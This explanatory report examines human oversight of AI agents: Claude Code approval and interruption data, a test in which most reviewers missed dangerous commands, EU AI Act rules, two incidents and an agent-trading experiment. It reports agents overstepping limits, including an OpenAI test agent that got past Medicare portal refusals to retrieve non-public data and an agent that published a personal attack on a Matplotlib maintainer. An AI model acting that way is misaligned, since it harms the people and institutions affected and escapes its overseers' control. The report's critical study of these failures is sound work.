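Few people open the pages an AI Overview cites, but a reader who doubts the overview can check it before acting. An agent that sends messages, submits forms or changes files may act before anyone can check what it is doing, so someone has to check its actions in advance or watch closely enough to stop it in time.

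Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic collected its first figures, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Users could turn on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking first.

### What changed as users gained experience

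Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. In the study, a turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

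Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

The increase was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that some users were trusting the agent with bigger jobs.

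### Watching the agent or leaving it alone

These figures could mean that people stop checking. Someone who has watched an agent succeed several hundred times may see little point in reading the next command.

Anthropic prefers another explanation, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. People who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next action instead. A shift from approving to watching would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rose together.

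The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Both rates are averages across many users, so the people who interrupt may not be the people who auto-approve. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely users supervise the agent. Part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they disliked.

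Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting something, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, but the records don't show whether they were watching.

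Results inside Anthropic are more encouraging. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention therefore need not mean worse results, at least when the users work for the company that built the agent.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement. About 0.8% (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though some of these may have been part of tests. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest (87%), even though mistakes on complex tasks are probably harder to spot. Claude made these classifications too, and it sometimes classified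 actions as having human involvement when they had none.

The agent provides some of the supervision itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. These stops help only if the agent detects the problem, and the study doesn't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

These findings describe one company's models, and those about experience come almost entirely from programming. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but there is no equivalent test for a research report. People who use search agents may therefore have less evidence for deciding when to step in, and they could supervise more or less closely than programmers do.

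### Do reviewers catch a dangerous command?

Records of approvals and interruptions can't show how many errors people miss. Anthropic's August 2026 article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* comes closer to showing this.

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That proves little by itself, because most requests are routine and even a perfect reviewer would approve those. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, so they evidently do read plans, which are easier to read than a string of commands. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

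Anthropic then tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

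Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Habit or fatigue probably explains some of that fall. But the later group may also have included more people who click through requests quickly, since they reach their fiftieth sooner and the article doesn't report whether the command's timing was randomized. Even early in a session, about five out of six testers let the command through, so fatigue can't be the main problem.

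The testers rejected only six commands that the automated check had allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the check alone, so adding a human reviewer of this kind would have made almost no difference.

Real users might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A programmer whose company's database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It was explaining why it would stop asking for approval by default, and its agent is more useful to customers if it can work for hours without a pause. Still, with a catch rate of 13.6%, manual approval is far from a reliable safeguard.

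The article's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Anthropic's safety systems flagged some sessions from May and June 2026 for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, and the systems may flag the two kinds of session at different rates, so the difference may not be due to the mode itself.

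Many people had stopped approving each action before Anthropic changed the default. By June, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The February study therefore covers approval habits under a default that Anthropic is now phasing out.

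### Why longer runs need better review

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long run. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 1% chance of a serious error, independent of the other steps. The chance of completing 50 steps without a serious error is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one.

If a reviewer catches half of the errors before they take effect, the chance of an uncaught error at each step falls to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one in 50 steps falls to 22%. In general, if p is the chance of an error at each step, c is the share that review catches and n is the number of steps, the chance of at least one uncaught error is:

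1 − (1 − p × (1 − c))ⁿ

The table keeps p at 1% and adds the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment.

| Share of errors caught | 10 steps | 50 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 39% | 78% |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | 9% | 38% | 76% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 8% | 35% | 73% |
| 50% (assumed) | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| 89% (automated check) | 1% | 5% | 15% |

A reviewer as inattentive as the average tester lowers the risk over 50 steps by only four percentage points. A 150-step run with a check that catches 89% of errors is still riskier than a 10-step run with no review. Runs of 150 steps are realistic for search agents, since Onweller and colleagues allowed theirs up to 150 tool calls.

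Most of a search agent's steps only open a page, so a 1% chance of serious error at every step is probably an overestimate for ordinary research. Errors also tend to cluster, because an agent that misreads one page may base its next ten searches on the mistake. For the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer runs go wrong, but the ones that do contain more errors.

### What the EU rule asks of an overseer

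The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for some systems. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name) must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
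- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The closest it comes is a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For everything else, oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

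Anthropic's testers could refuse, but nearly all of them failed to do so when it mattered. A high-risk system with a similar approval screen could satisfy several items on the list and still let most dangerous actions through. A regulator could object that this is not effective oversight, but the article sets no minimum share of dangerous actions that reviewers must catch.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A stream of nearly identical requests in the middle of a project is one such cause. Warning people about automation bias might make them more careful, but Anthropic did not test a warning, and fewer requests might help more.

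No agent has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses in areas such as employment and education, and a year later to AI in regulated products. Shortly before the first deadline, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed both dates. The law firm Orrick confirmed on 29 July, in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), that the amendments were in force. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

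### Whether a search agent falls under it

An agent that only answers general questions will usually fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the law has no separate category for agents and that high-risk duties apply to an agent only if it qualifies as a high-risk system. Transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content, but they do not require anyone to supervise the agent.

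A system can qualify if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. It can also qualify if its provider intends it for a use that the law lists under one of eight areas, which include employment, education, essential services, policing and the courts. A search agent built to plan holidays would not qualify, but one built to investigate and rank job applicants almost certainly would, since the list includes recruitment.

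The Commission's examples for courts draw fine distinctions between tools that all find legal decisions. Its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page treats a tool that searches case law by keyword as an ordinary search engine, outside the high-risk category. A public case-law database that accepts questions in everyday language and summarises the results is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But a tool is high-risk if it helps a judge decide a particular case by reading the facts, picking relevant precedents and suggesting how they apply.

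General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a product's intended purpose if the provider presents the product as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes.

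On that reading, Article 14 could cover a deep research product if its maker advertised it for every kind of office work and recruiters could readily use it to assess candidates. Adding a human approver would not by itself exempt the product, because the European Commission says in the same draft that human involvement does not change what a system is for. Dividing the work among several agents would not exempt it either, because under the draft, linked agents with a shared high-risk purpose count as one system.

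The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter on the law, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. If the final version drops or weakens the presumption, most general search agents will probably stay outside the oversight rule, even those that can submit forms and send messages.

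### How much control people should keep

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) want a firmer limit. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that developers should avoid building fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They reviewed agent products and research, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They favour semi-autonomous agents, which leave some control with people, although how safe those are depends on the task and on what the people actually do.

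In its February study, Anthropic opposed requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, writing that this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

These positions are partly compatible, since Mitchell and colleagues do not say that semi-autonomous agents need permission for each step, and Anthropic does not argue for agents that nobody can stop. They disagree more about how much control a person keeps when an agent works alone for 45 minutes and the person could intervene but may not be watching.

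The tester experiment supports Anthropic's objection to constant approval. If people approve nearly everything, the agent has almost as much freedom as it would without approval, and the approval screen may give everyone false confidence. This is also a problem for Mitchell and colleagues, because an agent can be classed as semi-autonomous even when its user approves its actions automatically.

But the experiment doesn't support Anthropic's preferred alternative, human monitoring, because it compared people who approved commands with an automated check, and nobody in it had to watch a long run and step in. Monitoring could easily be harder than approving commands. A permission request at least shows the user the dangerous command, whereas someone monitoring a run has to spot it among everything else the agent is doing. The experiment gives a reason to add automated checks, but no reason to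 think that people will notice what those checks miss.

A compromise would be for agents to ask for approval only before irreversible actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, agents would make about one request for every 125 actions, few enough for a person to read each one properly. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers' low catch rate early in their sessions suggests that making requests rare may not be enough, so each request would also have to make clear what could go wrong.

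This approach would suit a search agent that makes bookings or submits forms, because most of its other steps only open pages. It would not stop the agent from accepting a false document, since reading a page requires no approval. The person would then be approving a form that looked correct but was based on a false claim.

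## Two agents that acted without supervision: the Matplotlib article and the Medicare portal

In February 2026 an agent published an article attacking a volunteer programmer who had declined its code. In June an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian government website. In both cases the people affected could respond only after the agent had acted.

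### A declined contribution

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteer maintainers review the changes that other people propose, called pull requests, and each one has a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub. In February, an account called crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132, which proposed a change that might make Matplotlib slightly faster. The software developer Willison (2026) thought that the request was clearly AI-generated and that the account ran on the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

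The request addressed a task labelled "Good first issue", a label projects use to mark easy jobs for newcomers. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors. The project's volunteers had been coping with a large volume of AI-generated code, some pasted in by people and some submitted by agents.

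The agent, called MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to an article it had published about Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had closed the request because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", not because the code was bad. The agent also accused him of "gatekeeping". A newsletter article, *When Bots Byte Back*, reports second-hand that the agent looked up Shambaugh's coding history and personal information, accused him of discrimination and insecurity, and speculated about his psychological motives.

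The complaint was right that Shambaugh closed the request because an agent had submitted it. But he was applying the project's rule, and nothing in his coding history could show that he did so out of insecurity. Readers could check the closed request on GitHub but could not verify the claims about his motives.

In his first post about the incident, quoted on the blog jmason.ie (2026), Shambaugh wrote that closing the request had been routine and that the article was an attempt to damage his reputation. He thought a person who found the article by searching for his name would be confused, but he hoped they would ask him about it or check the record on GitHub. He was less sure how another agent would react. His worry was reasonable, given how readily Google and ChatGPT had repeated Thomas Germain's hot-dog claim.

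The blog's author at first found the episode funny, but came to think that Shambaugh had an extremely important point. The agent kept posting about the dispute. According to the blogger Matt in *Misaligned PRs*, it later apologised.

### Did a person steer the agent?

The pull request's public page shows what the account posted but not whether a person told it what to write. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* describes the agent as "likely prompted by its operator" and suggests that its owner disliked Shambaugh's doubts about AI-generated code in open-source projects. 404 Media was also wary of claims about autonomous agents, pointing to Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, where much of the supposed AI behaviour had clearly come from people.

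Willison, by contrast, thought the agent was autonomous enough to have responded to the closure by writing its own article. Matt considered whether a person was posing as a bot, but thought that from the outside it looked like a real autonomous bot.

This evidence doesn't settle whether a person directed the attack. The public page would look the same if someone had typed one sentence asking for an angry article. The owner could also have given the agent a combative personality in advance and then left it alone, setting the tone without choosing the target. To distinguish these possibilities, an investigator would need the agent's standing instructions and any messages its owner sent between the closure and the article. The owner's account would be weaker evidence, because an owner who had ordered the attack would have a reason to blame the agent.

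If the owner ordered the article, the incident was harassment by a person using a fast writing tool, and more human control over the agent would not have prevented it. If the owner knew nothing about the article, the incident is an example of the missing oversight that Jin and colleagues warned of. It is plausible that nobody ordered the attack, but the public evidence does not prove it.

### The quotations Shambaugh never gave

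The technology news site Ars Technica covered the affair on Friday 13 February, but its article included quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written or said. In one, he supposedly warned that even inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record".

According to Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, readers, including members of Ars Technica's own community, noticed that the quotations did not appear in the blog post the article linked to. Ars Technica withdrew the article. In its *Editor’s Note* (2026), dated 15 February, it admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called their publication "a serious failure of our standards". It said it had reviewed other recent work and found no further cases. Ars Technica later dismissed the reporter, according to Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy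 Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026).

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the quotations came from ChatGPT or a similar tool. He thought someone had asked it to collect quotations from his blog, which blocks AI agents, and that it made some up when it could not open the page. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392*, an author of the article reportedly said later that he had mistaken an AI paraphrase of the source text for direct quotations, which would mean the tool did have access to the text. The author was in a better position to know than Shambaugh, but he had a reason to prefer the more innocent explanation.

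Either way, someone could have caught the mistake by comparing a few sentences with a public blog post. It was clear who was responsible, because a journalist had chosen to use the tool and the site had published the article under its own name. Ars Technica corrected the record within days. Shambaugh could not count on a similar correction from the agent, whose article had no editor.

### What a reviewer could have stopped

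If the agent acted alone, it chose badly after the maintainer closed its pull request. It could have moved on to another project or argued for its code, but it wrote about the maintainer's character. Nobody had to approve the article before it appeared. A person asked to approve it would have had a good chance of stopping it, because an article accusing a named volunteer of discrimination is much easier to understand than the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers mostly missed.

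Shambaugh found the article quickly because the agent posted the link where he would see it. Without the link, he might have found out much later, perhaps from an employer or a stranger who had searched for his name. Even so, he found it too late to prevent the harm, because other people could already read and copy it.

It was harder to establish who was responsible, because the article appeared under the agent's name and readers could not tell from it which person should correct it or apologise. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a profile of Shambaugh in a magazine for actuaries, imagines agents writing the profession's articles and exams, and assumes that the profession would quickly identify and discipline the people responsible for them. Matplotlib's volunteers can close a request, but they have no comparable power over whoever runs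 an agent.

### A research question about medical spending

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system, run by the government agency Services Australia. Researchers use its statistics portal to look up aggregate figures. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally and asked an agent to find information online about public spending on medicine, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* explains.

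Documents that the government presented to parliament in November give the fullest account. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, uses them to build a timeline. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and then turned to the Medicare portal. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public data.

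The portal had refused some of the agent's requests before that. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said that the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. OpenAI was reporting on its own agent, but ITPro notes that the portal does not hold individuals' private data, which is stronger evidence that patient records were not accessed.

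TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. Albanese later called the direct implications minor. The indirect consequences included a forensic investigation, a government taskforce and plans to move the portal's data to a newer platform.

At first the breach seemed to involve only one website. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's dealings with three others, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal" and that it had accessed only public information there. By early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites. The November documents show that the agent had tried to get non-public data from the Institute.

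The agent should have reported that some of the figures were not available. An outcome reward gives no credit for such an answer. If OpenAI used one in this test, getting around the refusal would have been the only way to get a better score. That is a guess about the test, and although such a reward would explain the agent's behaviour, it would not excuse it.

### Eighty-three days

Services Australia received the email about the breach 83 days after the breach happened. TechRadar counts 84 days, from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The table uses only Australian dates.

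| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves non-public data | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff first look at the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |

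OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing past tests and training runs for unintended behaviour. It had begun the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the breach while it was happening or for several weeks afterwards.

Services Australia did no better. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated". If he is right, the agency's defences could refuse a request but did not alert anyone when an agent got around the refusal.

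Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more facts first. That can explain only part of the delay. Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days of the email arriving, including a weekend, although it knew much less than OpenAI about what the agent had done. OpenAI may have been slower because it was investigating many incidents at once, but it could have sent a short warning while it checked the details. Kwon accepted this, saying the company had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

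The company then sent the notice to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where it sat for about 36 hours until a routine daily check. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, and a phone call to a senior official could have avoided most of that delay.

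Kwon opened his evidence with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future, monitor models more closely during training and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. The review was costing more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised processors to search some 50 petabytes of data. These measures should shorten the wait before a victim hears about a breach, but only the closer monitoring has much chance of preventing one.

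### Stopping an agent at the first refusal

A person watching the Medicare run could have stopped it when the portal refused access, or earlier, when the Institute's site did. But OpenAI told the Australian government that its review covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs, and no company can assign a person to watch each one. The stop button that the EU's Article 14 would require for high-risk systems is of little use in runs that nobody is watching.

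Anthropic's figures suggest a compromise in which agents ask for approval only before irreversible actions. This would have suited the Matplotlib case, because nobody can fully take back a published accusation. It might have missed the Medicare breach, because opening a file looks reversible and an automated check might not distinguish it from reading any of the thousands of harmless pages a search agent visits.

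A better trigger for the Medicare case would be a website denying the agent access and the agent trying another way in. Software could pause the agent at that point and ask a person whether to continue. Websites also refuse requests for routine reasons such as heavy traffic or an expired link, so the software would need to ignore those refusals or people would soon start approving everything. The person would need to see what the agent had asked for, why the site had refused and what the agent proposed to do next. With that information, most people would probably have told it to leave the portal alone.

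Such a pause works only if the agent's owner installs it, so website owners must assume that some agents will lack one. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in safeguards for their websites. This is sensible, because some people will send agents to break in deliberately, but it is awkward advice from the company whose agent had just broken in by accident. An alert from the portal in June would have helped whoever had sent the agent.

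### Possible, but how common?

The two incidents prove at most that agents can do such things, not how often they do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which it found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The test conditions were unlike public use, so this rate doesn't establish how often agents take such actions in public use either.

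OpenAI's review gives some idea of scale. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents had done things their users did not intend. Dividing that number by the billions of agent runs would not give a reliable incident rate, because one organisation may have suffered several incidents, the review was still going on, and many of the runs may have had no internet access. Even a very low rate per run can mean many victims when a company runs agents on this scale.

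Public products could have a higher or lower rate. It could be lower because OpenAI's internal agent lacked some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. It could be higher because customers may give their agents passwords, email accounts and permission to publish. Few customers will search their old records for mistakes. Anthropic told the October hearing that it had found no similar cases involving Australian government websites, but how reassuring this is depends on how thorough its search was.

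### Who answers for what an agent does

OpenAI developed the model, ran the test and apologised for the result, so there was little doubt that it was responsible for the Medicare breach. It was less clear whether anyone had committed a crime. Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, but these offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says nobody intended the agent to do this.

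HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but the evidence it gives does not establish this. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a separate review it had ordered in September, and accepted them all. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists among the main plans a new regulator that could penalise AI companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report security incidents quickly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that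 engages in harmful conduct and have not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

That offence would largely avoid the problem of intent, because a court would not have to decide what an agent meant to do or whether an engineer knew about it. The court would instead examine what the company had done beforehand, such as whether its software paused agents that tried to get around a refusal. So far the offence is only an option for the government to consider, and much would depend on what the courts accepted as reasonable.

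The review also recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome a reporting duty. Such a duty would address the 29 days between the company's internal record and its email, but not the 54 days before that, because a company cannot report what it hasn't noticed. It could also discourage companies from searching their old records for incidents, since they would have to report only the ones they knew about. HeadTopics reports that companies are expected to receive some protection from penalties if they report in time, which would reduce that problem. Independent checks of a company's records would reduce it further.

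The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders cannot judge how well it examined its own part in the delay. Albanese suggested that the findings were withheld for national security reasons. Marles said that the full report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections". That is hard to reconcile with a breach that Services Australia did not detect and an email that it did not open for a day and a half. Services Australia also helped carry out the review, which is a good reason to publish the findings.

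The Australian proposals fit the Matplotlib incident less well, because the language model's developer, the programmers who built OpenClaw and the person who ran the agent could all have been separate parties. A "failure to prevent" offence aimed at the model's developer would not cover the person who ran the agent, who could most easily have read the article before it was published. It might not apply to the developer either, if a court decided that an insulting article was not the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. The most practical remedy for Shambaugh would be a rule that every agent able to publish or send messages must carry the name of a person or company responsible for it. This rule would not have stopped the article, but he would have known whom to ask to take it down.

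## Unequal agents in one market: Anthropic's Project Deal

The people harmed by the Matplotlib article and the Medicare breach had no agent acting for them. When both sides of a transaction use agents, the person with the weaker agent can also lose out. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a small market among its employees and chose at random who got the stronger agent.

### Availability, quality and quantity

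Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, trace unequal outcomes to the availability, quality and quantity of agents. Availability means that a person can get an agent and use it, which depends partly on price, language and digital skills. Quality includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and disposition. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Quantity matters because someone with many agents can try several approaches to a task at once. A group of less capable agents can sometimes outperform a single better one, although the group helps less if its agents are so alike that they repeat each other's work.

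Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to agents differs from unequal access to earlier tools. A person with many agents can hand over whole tasks, which is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. Agents also compete directly with each other. When two neighbours' agents haggle over a bicycle, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, whereas one neighbour's better accounting software doesn't make the other's accounts any worse.

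The difference isn't absolute, since people have always hired lawyers and brokers to compete for them, and the rich can hire better ones. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge this and ask, without answering, whether agents call for stricter standards of fairness because they act autonomously and are easy to multiply. Much of their argument extrapolates from existing trends, and they call for controlled contests between stronger and weaker agents. Project Deal is one such contest, but it tests only the effect of agent quality, because every participant had exactly one agent.

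### Four copies of the same market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office let Claude trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the agent's standing instructions. Each participant had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

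The agents traded on Slack, the messaging platform Anthropic uses. Software gave them turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody approved the deals or advised the agents once trading began. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the runs differed or which one would count. They exchanged goods according to run A, so nobody lost money because of a weaker agent.

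In run A, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) criticises earlier research for mostly testing agents on single tasks or in structured two-agent exchanges. Project Deal's agents traded real goods and had to find a trading partner before bargaining.

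### What the stronger model gained

The table shows how much difference Opus made compared with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
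| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Some price gaps were much larger. The same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

The median price in the four markets was $12 and the mean was $20.05. The mean is the better baseline for average price differences, because a few expensive items can raise both. Relative to the mean, Opus earned sellers about 13% more and saved buyers about 12%.

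Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model. It appears to come from comparing simple averages over different items, so it probably exaggerates Haiku buyers' disadvantage. Anthropic acknowledges that even the smaller estimates could be too high, because Opus agents may have picked better opportunities.

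Because the assignment was random, the model probably caused the difference in the number of deals. But that estimate compares each person's results in runs B and C, so it depends on the people whose model changed between those runs, and Anthropic counts only 28 of them.

Some of the Opus users' extra deals may also be ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The four runs produced 782 deals, 186 of them in run A and an average of about 199 in each of the other three. Two of those three runs included Haiku agents, so there is no sign that weaker agents reduced trade overall, although separate counts for each run might show otherwise. If Opus agents just reached willing partners sooner, giving everyone Opus would not give everyone two more deals.

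### Did people notice a worse agent?

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four runs and rated the deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. This is plausible, and the disadvantage would be even harder to notice in an ordinary market, where people would see only one result. But the rankings are weak evidence for it, because at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the Opus run for the result to be statistically significant. A moderate preference could easily have gone undetected.

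People may also have noticed the difference and not cared. Someone might sensibly prefer a bundle that included a book they wanted over one that left them a few dollars richer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people to guess which agent had got them better prices.

### When instructions matter

Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for a tough one. One employee told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from sellers who wanted an aggressive agent sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set higher asking prices. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on selling prices. They also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the prices buyers paid.

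Anthropic says that model quality mattered much more than instructions. But the comparison is uneven, because models were assigned randomly while people chose their own instructions. The estimated effects on the likelihood of a sale were also similar, at 5.2 percentage points for aggressive instructions and 6.6 for Opus, and neither was statistically significant.

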